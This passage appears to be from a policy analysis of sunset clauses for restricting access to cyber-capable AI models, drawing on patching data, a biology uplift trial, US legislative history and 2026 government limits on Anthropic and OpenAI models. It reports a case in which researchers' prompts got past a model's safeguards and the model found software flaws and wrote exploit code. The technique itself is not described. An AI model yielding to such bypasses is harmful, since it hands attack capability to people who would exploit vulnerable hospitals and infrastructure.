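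Changes within one dataset are more informative than comparisons between datasets. By the middle of 2026, attackers do not seem to have become much quicker to exploit new flaws. Garrity's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which suggests that they got faster, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. That is back to about the level that Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* gives for 2024. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in the two previous years.

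Vendors also need time to write the patch. Lbath and colleagues found that this step had not slowed noticeably in 2026, although Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched open-source flaws kept growing.

### How many systems remain exposed

The median repair time can stay the same while more machines go unrepaired. Qualys tracked flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited by attackers, and counted each occurrence of a flaw as one instance. Abbasi reports that the median repair time held steady at 9 days in 2025, but the share of instances still open 28 days after listing rose from 27% to 35%. About 9% of the year's instances, or 47 million, had no prospect of repair in the near term.

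The share of instances still open and the size of the backlog can also move in opposite directions. Over four years, the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. The open share therefore fell from 45% to 35% while the backlog grew almost sixfold. People could cite the falling share to argue for ending a limit or the growing backlog to argue for keeping it.

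Both figures leave out attacks that don't need a software flaw. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) attributes 31% of breaches to exploited flaws. Most of the rest start with things like stolen passwords and deceptive phone calls, which even perfect patching would do little to prevent.

The bigger limitation for now is the age of the data. Attackers got a downloadable substitute for Mythos Preview in September 2026, so its offense window opened for most of them around then. Verizon's incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Garrity's data end in June, and Rapid7's latest quarter ended in September. Almost all the current figures describe the period before the window opened. They are a useful baseline, but they can't show whether the window has done much harm, let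 alone whether it has closed.

### The same indicators in biology

Biology has equivalents for all of these indicators, but they are harder to interpret. Attacks with engineered pathogens are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of what attackers can do. Researchers have to rely more on testing models and assessing how easily someone could get the necessary materials.

One coverage measure is the share of synthetic DNA orders that suppliers screen for dangerous sequences. The industry's main screening consortium has long said that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity, though this is a share of capacity, not orders. Coverage of 80% also protects people less here than in patching. A hospital that installs a patch is safe from that attack even if other hospitals don't install it, but an attacker who wants DNA can look for a supplier that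 doesn't screen, so everybody remains at risk. Most of the benefit may come only when coverage is nearly complete.

The first COVID-19 vaccines, which took about eleven months, are the obvious benchmark for the speed of countermeasures. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of 100 days. Meeting that goal in an exercise would be encouraging, but a vaccine is easier to make for a familiar family of viruses than for an unfamiliar pathogen.

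Detection capacity could be measured by how many people a new pathogen infects before anyone notices it. If infections double every three and a half days, noticing an outbreak two weeks earlier means finding it at a sixteenth of the size. Health agencies can estimate the number infected before detection for natural diseases, but someone who designs a pathogen might try to make it harder to notice.

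### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, it has been unclear whether a window has even opened. Toner thought in April 2025 that the head start had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much such models helped novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants got safety training but no lessons in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

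The main outcome was whether participants completed all three tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Other results were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

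The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also can't show how much later models would help. Participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. These models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a better model could avoid. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as an estimate of worst-case risk, since models, tools and users' skills keep improving. The trial left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and it did not test whether models help trained biologists.

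Trials may also be too slow. Hong and colleagues ran sessions for two months and published almost six months after the last one. If open-weight models catch up in biology about as fast as they have in hacking, results from a similar trial begun on the day of a model's launch would come out after the model's head start had ended. A faster trial, or an early private report to whoever controls access, would help.

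### Hidden attacks, unchecked claims and misleading targets

Attackers have good reason to hide a successful intrusion unless they want a ransom. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that espionage intrusions in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Cases involving one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, but organizations typically keep activity logs for 90 days, so the evidence of how such an intrusion began has usually gone by the time the victim discovers it. A low number of reported attacks in a quarter may therefore mean only that attackers were careful, and a count of attacks from September 2026 may not be reasonably complete until well into 2027.

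Restricted access also makes the developer's claims hard to check, because most researchers can't test the model themselves. IAPS wrote in April that most evaluations of AI hacking ability, including those of Mythos, relied mainly on developers' reports. Anthropic published a ledger of the flaws it had found so that outsiders could follow its progress, but Garrity found that the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries after more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. Anthropic has since published newer totals. A government institute with early access, such as AISI, can partly solve this problem if it is allowed to publish what it finds.

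When a limit depends on a number, people who want to keep or end the limit have a reason to influence the number. If the clock starts when a scan detects a flaw, an organization can shorten its measured repair time by scanning less often. The choice of list also matters. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, of which CISA had listed only 12. A milestone based on CISA's list would ignore the other 49, and would be easier to meet if CISA added flaws more slowly.

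Averages can also hide a small group that remains unprotected. Suppose a flaw affects a million machines, 20,000 of them in hospitals. If 60% of the hospital machines and 18% of the others are still vulnerable after a month, the overall figure is 18.8%. Repairing every hospital machine would lower it by only 1.2 percentage points, so an official could improve the average more by concentrating on the other machines.

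### A milestone for patching

A milestone can deal with some of these problems if it measures the weakness that the restricted capability exploits. Suppose a developer restricts a hosted model because it can turn a newly published patch into a working attack within hours. The danger of general release then depends largely on how many machines stay unpatched in the following weeks. The limit could end once two conditions hold for two quarters in a row:

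- At most 20% of instances are still open 28 days after CISA lists a flaw.
- At most 30% are still open in each of three sectors: hospitals, water and power.

Qualys recorded 35% in 2025 and 27% in 2024, its best year, so a 20% threshold would require a real improvement. A 5% threshold would in practice make the limit permanent, because about 9% of instances have no prospect of repair. The second condition would catch the hospitals in the example above. Requiring two quarters makes it less likely that one lucky result ends the limit.

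Twenty-eight days is generous, since 71% of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked began within a week of disclosure. According to Garrity, CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. A seven-day mark would better reflect how soon exploitation begins, but it would be much harder to meet.

The federal Bureau of Cyber Statistics that IAPS has proposed would be a natural choice to do the measuring, which should not be left to the developer or to a company that sells security products. The bureau could combine data from several scanning companies and inspect a random sample of hospitals and utilities itself. Random inspections would help because Qualys's data probably come mostly from organizations that pay for scanning, and those that don't may well be slower to patch. The bureau could also add flaws that other trackers have confirmed, so that the result would not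 depend on CISA's list alone.

The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose that lifting the limit while the window is still open costs $400 million a month in additional attacks, and that keeping it after the window has closed costs $100 million a month, because excluded defenders work with weaker tools. The bureau reports every three months. If E is the total cost of lifting too early and L the cost of an unnecessary wait until the next report, lifting is better when the chance that the window has closed is greater than

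E / (E + L)

| Situation | Cost of lifting too early (E) | Cost of waiting needlessly (L) | Confidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model; the developer restores the limit after 3 months | $1.2 billion | $300 million | 80% |
| Open weights; the window lasts 12 more months | $4.8 billion | $300 million | 94% |
| Hosted model; most attackers already have a substitute, so added attacks cost $50 million a month | $150 million | $300 million | 33% |

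The dollar amounts are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. Releasing weights requires the most confidence because the developer can't undo it. Once attackers have a substitute, waiting for strong proof that defenses are ready makes much less sense, even if many machines are still unpatched. A limit that ended only when defenders met the 20% condition could therefore outlast its usefulness by years. Defenders would not have met that condition in any year that Qualys measured, while attackers have recently needed only about six months to get a substitute.

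## How an expiry rule can be written

A fixed end date would keep a limit on access from outlasting its usefulness, but it might lift the limit before hospitals finished patching. Legislators have faced the same problem with wiretaps, guns and export controls, and have tried several kinds of expiry rule. The rules differ mainly in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

| Rule | Who must act | If nobody acts | Who has to make the case |
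| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | Supporters of the limit, who need a new law | The limit ends | Supporters |
| Date with renewal by vote | The legislature, at a scheduled vote | The limit ends | Supporters |
| Milestone only | Whoever certifies that defenders have met it | The limit continues | Opponents |
| Threshold that rises automatically | Anyone who wants to stop the rise | The limit covers fewer existing models each year | Supporters |
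| Periodic review without expiry | The reviewer, then the legislature | The limit continues | Opponents |

A legislature can always pass a new law to extend a restriction, so a fixed expiry date differs from a renewable one mainly in procedure. A renewal procedure can guarantee a vote, require evidence beforehand and cap the length of each extension. Without one, supporters need a new bill, and a committee chair who dislikes the restriction can let it expire by not acting on that bill.

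Suppose a rule restricts every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the threshold doubles each year. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer be restricted after two years, when the threshold reaches 4 × 10^26. A rising threshold fits Toner's view that capabilities get cheaper and spread anyway. Nobody has to judge whether defenders are ready, but the threshold rises even if they aren't. Training methods also improve, so a model just below next year's threshold could be more dangerous than one just above this year's.

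### Why a milestone or a date alone is not enough

A restriction that ends only when a milestone is certified can last forever, even if defenders do well. If the agency that measures patching loses its funding, nobody can certify the result and the restriction continues. Officials may also hesitate to certify it, since the public would blame them for an attack that followed but would hardly notice a few more months of restriction. The American atomic secrecy law of 1946 barred some exchanges of information until Congress declared that international safeguards were in place, which it never did.

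A date can end a limit too soon because nobody knows in advance how long defenders will need, and no single date suits both fast and slow defenders. Under Commey's assumption about waiting times, a company that takes five months on average to deploy protection has a 30% chance of still being unprotected after six months. For a hospital that takes two years on average, the chance is 78%. A two-year limit would lower these figures to about 1% and 37%. But if attackers take six months on average to get a substitute, they would have a 98% chance of getting one within those two years.

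A common compromise is to end the limit at a milestone or on a date, whichever comes first, and to allow renewal only on published evidence. The limit can then end early if defenders are quick, and the date ends it if nobody measures whether the milestone has been reached. If defenders are slow, whoever wants more time has to show why. Under a "whichever comes later" rule, the limit could last forever because the milestone might never be reached.

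### Research on temporary laws

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made a well-known case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators facing a newly recognized risk often have to act before they know much about it. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. It also gives later legislators more control over the agency that carries out the law, because the agency needs their votes to keep its powers. But legislators have to spend time on renewals that a permanent law wouldn't need.

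An expiry date that can be renewed suits AI models well because new information arrives quickly. In April 2026, nobody knew how soon attackers would have a substitute for Mythos Preview. By the end of September, the answer was largely clear from GLM-5.3, so a renewal decision in October could have been much better informed than the original decision.

Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes laws that simply expire from experimental laws, which a government tries out for a limited time or on a limited group to learn from the results. She emphasizes evaluating both, because an expiry date doesn't produce evidence by itself. Project Glasswing resembled an experiment in some ways, since some organizations got Mythos Preview and others didn't. If Anthropic had planned from the start to compare how quickly the two groups fixed their flaws,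 it would have had better evidence about when to widen access.

Figures on how often legislators renew temporary measures are scarce. The broadest come from American states. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states passed laws that would abolish agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. In 1982 the advocacy group Common Cause counted about 1,500 reviews and found that the states had abolished roughly one agency in five. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Many of the abolished agencies were minor boards, so the rate is probably a poor guide to how often legislators would let security powers expire, since they have more reason to fear giving those up.

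### American security laws that were meant to expire

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It set a new expiry date for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and demands for business records, and for a 2004 provision on suspects with no known link to a foreign group. Congress then repeatedly extended all three.

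The three provisions lapsed on June 1, 2015. Congress revived them a day later in the USA FREEDOM Act, which passed the House 338 to 88 and the Senate 67 to 32. The act also ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed two years earlier. The provisions lapsed again on March 15, 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a bill, but investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before that date. The expiry dates gave Congress a chance to correct the program once the public knew about it. But most of the temporary provisions became permanent, and the rest took more than 18 years to end.

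Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Congress kept it in force in each of the votes below.

| Year | House | Senate | New expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 (enactment) | 293–129 | 69–28 | December 2012 |
| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | December 2017 |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | December 2023 |
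| 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | April 2026 |

Before the 2024 vote, Congress had postponed the expiry by four months. A proposal to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages then failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The renewal lasted two years instead of five or six, but it widened the range of companies that had to assist. An expiry date can therefore lead to a stronger power as well as a weaker one. A lapse in April 2024 would also not have stopped the surveillance at once, because a court had just approved the program's yearly certifications, which could have kept it running into 2025.

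The House first approved the federal ban on certain semiautomatic "assault weapons" in May 1994 by only 216 to 214, and it became law that September with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, but as an amendment to a bill on lawsuits against gun makers, which the Senate then rejected by 90 to 8. The ban expired on September 13, 2004. After ten years, it was still unclear whether the ban had worked, partly because people could keep the weapons and magazines they already owned. A sunset clause can thus end a rule before its effects are clear, and whether it is renewed may depend on which bill the renewal is attached to.

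The Export Administration Act, the main law for controlling exports with both civilian and military uses, lapsed several times, and the longest lapse began in August 2001. President Bush kept the controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act by declaring a national emergency, which he and his successors renewed every year. The controls relied on that emergency until 2018, when Congress passed a new export control law with no expiry date. For those 17 years, the Act's expiry made little difference to most exporters. An end date for a limit on AI models would have as little effect if officials could impose the same limit under another statute.

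In other cases an expiry date harms defenders. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about attacks with each other and the government. It had a ten-year limit and lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown, which left companies able to share information but with less legal protection. Congress revived the law six weeks later, at first only until the end of January 2026. In *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Mollenkamp reported in June that objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had helped stall a long renewal. Legislators who objected to the agency could therefore hold up a law that mainly helps companies defend themselves. The expiry date on a distribution limit should apply only to the restriction, not to the programs that help people patch.

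### The Great American AI Act's three-year limit

The best-known expiry date in the AI bills of 2026 applies to a limit on state regulation, not to a limit on access to models. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The states would then regain that power unless Congress acted. Dean Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* had proposed a similar three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of rules.

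Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that an earlier attempt to block state AI laws began as a ten-year moratorium, and that its supporters offered five years as a compromise before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The 2026 draft was shorter and narrower, but Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", according to Mollenkamp. He may have reasoned that three years is a long time in AI, or that Congress would probably renew the override.

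The draft also sets an expiry date that could do damage. Three years after enactment, it would end the authorities of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would evaluate models and license outside auditors. Future of Privacy Forum notes that from 2028, CAISI's director would recommend each year whether to update key definitions. This is a periodic review without an expiry date of its own, but it would stop if Congress let those authorities lapse, and no obvious replacement would be left to judge whether a model was still dangerous. The draft would also extend the 2015 information-sharing law through fiscal 2035, so its drafters evidently recognized that short expiry dates don't suit every security program.

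### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Obernolte introduced in July, goes much further toward a real expiry rule. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, so the Secretary could use one to limit access to vetted users.

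A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, or 135 days without a renewal. Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it as soon as those criteria were met or the imminent risk had passed. To renew a final order, the Secretary would have to make a new written finding based on current facts and publish the renewal, with redactions where necessary. This is very close to a rule that ends a limit at a milestone or on a date, whichever comes first, and allows renewal only on evidence.

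However, the Secretary could renew an order any number of times. Congress would receive a copy within three days but wouldn't have to vote. A five-year restriction would take about 20 final orders and renewals, each lasting 90 days, and no legislator would have to support it publicly. The Secretary would also write the criteria for lifting each order, and these could depend on the developer's filters, like Anthropic's condition for releasing Fable 5, rather than on defenders.

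At a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports it. Once the order was final, the burden of proof would shift to the challenger, who would have the harder task of convincing a court that the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under the bill, only the developer could request the hearing or apply to have an order lifted. A hospital that had lost access to a useful model would have to persuade the developer to apply, and a developer with a profitable restricted product might not want to.

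It is also unclear whether the order would have to end once attackers had a substitute. For weapons, including cyber weapons, the bill counts only assistance that "is not publicly available", so a downloadable model with the same skills might remove the grounds for the order. But a separate exception for public information excludes information from foundation models, the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots, so it would not cover information from GLM-5.3. The Secretary could also cite the risk of a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the bill defines without mentioning public availability. A clear rule on substitutes would settle the question before a dispute arose.

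The bill addresses the problem that made the Export Administration Act's expiry meaningless. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to justify the same restriction on another ground, such as foreign policy, and a court would have to decide whether the stated reason was genuine.

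The FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for the emergency power itself or for the bill's override of some state laws. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An official would review this threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. Unlike the threshold in the doubling example, this one would stay at 10^26 if the official did nothing, so it would cover more developers as computing got cheaper.

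### MONITOR and SAFE

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two more bills had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Unlike a sunset clause, licensing keeps the model from the public if officials do nothing, and the developer has to make the case for release. Automatic approval after a deadline would change this, but it would also allow a dangerous model to be released whenever the agency fell behind.

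The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block those that seem too dangerous. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers and says the bill would adapt as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Adapting could mean loosening a restriction or tightening it. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. That is about three times as long as attackers have recently needed to get a substitute for a restricted model.

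Neither Jacobs's statement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions an end date for access limits under MONITOR or SAFE. The only known expiry terms for such limits in these proposals are therefore the 45-day and 90-day periods in the July version of FRONTIER, which the Secretary could extend indefinitely. That version would not end limits that a company sets itself, so Anthropic could keep Mythos restricted for as long as it liked.

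### A model clause

A short clause could combine a date, a milestone and a rule on substitutes. The clause relies on the Bureau of Cyber Statistics that IAPS has proposed, and "the patching milestone" means a numerical target like the one described earlier for hospitals, water and power.

> This restriction ends on the earliest of these dates: (a) 180 days after it takes effect; (b) the day the Bureau of Cyber Statistics finds that defenders have met the patching milestone; or (c) the day the Bureau finds that most attackers can obtain an equivalent capability elsewhere. The Bureau shall publish its measurements monthly. The Secretary may extend date (a) once, by up to 90 days, after publishing evidence that ending the restriction would probably do more harm than keeping it. Any further extension requires a vote of Congress. No official may impose the same restriction under another law.

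In the hypothetical hospital case above, the restriction starts on February 1, a rival publishes a similar open-weight model on July 1, and hospitals finish patching their servers on October 1. Suppose the Bureau tests the rival model and confirms on July 15 that it's an adequate substitute for most attackers. The restriction ends that day, eleven weeks before the hospitals are ready. Capable attackers gain little, since they already have the rival model, and hospitals that didn't qualify for access can now use the better, previously restricted model to look for flaws. But amateurs who can't run a large open-weight model do gain something. If the Bureau expected them to cause most of the harm, the word "most" in (c) would be a poor test, and the drafters should replace it with a measure of expected damage.

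If the rival's model never appears, the restriction expires on July 31 unless the Secretary acts. The Bureau's figures show that hospitals need two more months, so the Secretary publishes the figures with an estimate of the likely harm and extends the restriction to October 29. The restriction ends in early October, when the Bureau confirms that the hospitals have finished and defenders have met the milestone.

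Because the limit ends by default, a Secretary who missed the July deadline would leave hospitals exposed for two months. The developer could reduce the harm by continuing to restrict the model voluntarily, since the clause binds only the government. That voluntary restriction would have no end date unless the developer adopted a similar clause itself, with an independent auditor deciding on extensions.

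## Government limits on AI models in 2026 and how they ended

The US government first limited access to particular AI models in June 2026, when no law contained an expiry clause like this one. It put export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 series. Both limits formally ended within three weeks, which makes them an early test of the fifth premise, that whoever imposes a limit will lift it.

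### The executive order of June 2

President Trump had shortly before signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

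The order does not say whether officials can ask for more than 30 days, what happens if they find something alarming, or how long the partners should have the model before the public does. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that general release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. The order would still allow a developer to release its model to everyone on day 31, or even on day 1, because the review is voluntary.

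The section on frontier models also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. A department can still require a license under another law, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

Officials finished the review framework by the August deadline but kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models, so a review could delay a closed model while an open-weight equivalent spread freely. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, which makes a review more likely to delay a launch.

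The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). But they could not scan or photograph the final version, and Axios reported in September that they were essentially relying on memory. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. The final version may well have a rule for day 31, but the public could not hold officials to it.

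The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how officials have applied the framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited set of organizations and then more widely. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes an earlier delay for safety testing as OpenAI's own decision, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether a government review also affected the timing.

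### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's concerns reached the government, and the administration thought Anthropic failed to take them seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

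On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the order also affected the NSA, which had been using Mythos.

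Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, confidentially tell a single company that it needs a license. The letter relied on a power to set "interim controls" on emerging technology and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown says in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that concern about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, but that using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide is unprecedented.

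It is also doubtful that answering a prompt is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users never receive the model's weights or source code, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that the controls had not gone through interagency review and had not needed it (S&P Global, 2026).

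The government loosened the controls on June 26. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. About 100 organizations on an attached list, roughly half as many as in Glasswing, could use Mythos 5 again without a license. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" and could change the list "at any time".

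He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach forbidden users. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who reported on the letter for Reuters, write that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department again reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

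Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

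Anthropic also reproduced Amazon's findings with other models. GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the controls kept nothing in Amazon's report from attackers, who could have used other models from the start. But officials may not have known on June 12 how far the bypass extended, and a technique that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

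### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26, the same day the Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos 5.

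The case for holding back GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, was debatable. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting security flaws, but it had not produced a complete working attack on Chromium or Firefox by itself. OpenAI judged it better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

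OpenAI accepted the request as a "short-term step" toward general release "in the coming weeks". It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users who need them. OpenAI did not set a release date or specify a test result that would end the preview.

CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8 cited a source saying that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

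That may be correct on paper, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The denial also makes it hard to say who was responsible for ending the limit. If the government never imposed a limit, nobody can ask it to publish criteria for lifting one or challenge in court a refusal to do so.

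### What ended each limit

| Limit | Formal duration | What happened before it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls on Mythos 5, for about 100 approved organizations | June 12 to 26 (14 days) | Talks, a government list of users |
| Controls on Mythos 5 for everyone else, and on Fable 5 | June 12 to 30 (18 days) | Talks, a new classifier, commitments to the government |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 (13 days) | Tests by CAISI, talks |

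None of these limits is known to have had an end date. US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Even after the partial clearance, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the officials.

The new classifier, which dealt with the reported bypass, helps explain why Fable 5 returned. Safeguard changes explain much less about the return of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design and came back four days earlier. The changes that mattered for Mythos seem to have been who could use it and what Anthropic promised. Tests may have settled the matter for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had no known threshold to meet. Negotiation is the only thing all three cases clearly have in common.

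Nobody tied the end of a limit to defenders' progress. The executive order did include defensive measures, such as a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which agencies had until July 2 to set up. Commerce withdrew the export controls two days before that deadline. The controls had lasted eighteen days, barely longer than open-source maintainers took on average to patch one serious flaw. The government in effect adopted the condition Anthropic had set for itself, better safeguards on the model, and did not consider the software the model could attack.

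### Security measure or discretionary power

The episode can look like a security measure working as intended. Officials learned of a possible bypass in a model available to hundreds of millions of people and had the model shut off three days after its release. They restored access for selected defenders after two weeks and lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. A process with more safeguards for the company might have taken weeks to begin, and a serious bypass could have done damage in the meantime.

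Critics say the government gained the power to approve models without published criteria. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the later framework as voluntary "in name only". The two think tanks are on different sides of American politics, so the criticism is not just partisan.

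Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) asks for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, and objects that the June 12 letter met none of these standards. The company also warned that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, almost no frontier developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

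The security concern may have been genuine, but that doesn't answer the critics, because nothing in the reported terms would have ended the controls if the talks had failed. Lutnick also made Anthropic's freedom to keep selling Fable 5 depend partly on its cooperation over future models, which Amazon's report did not cover. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and had strong reasons to settle. A company willing to fight longer might have had a very different experience.

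### What 18 days can show about longer limits

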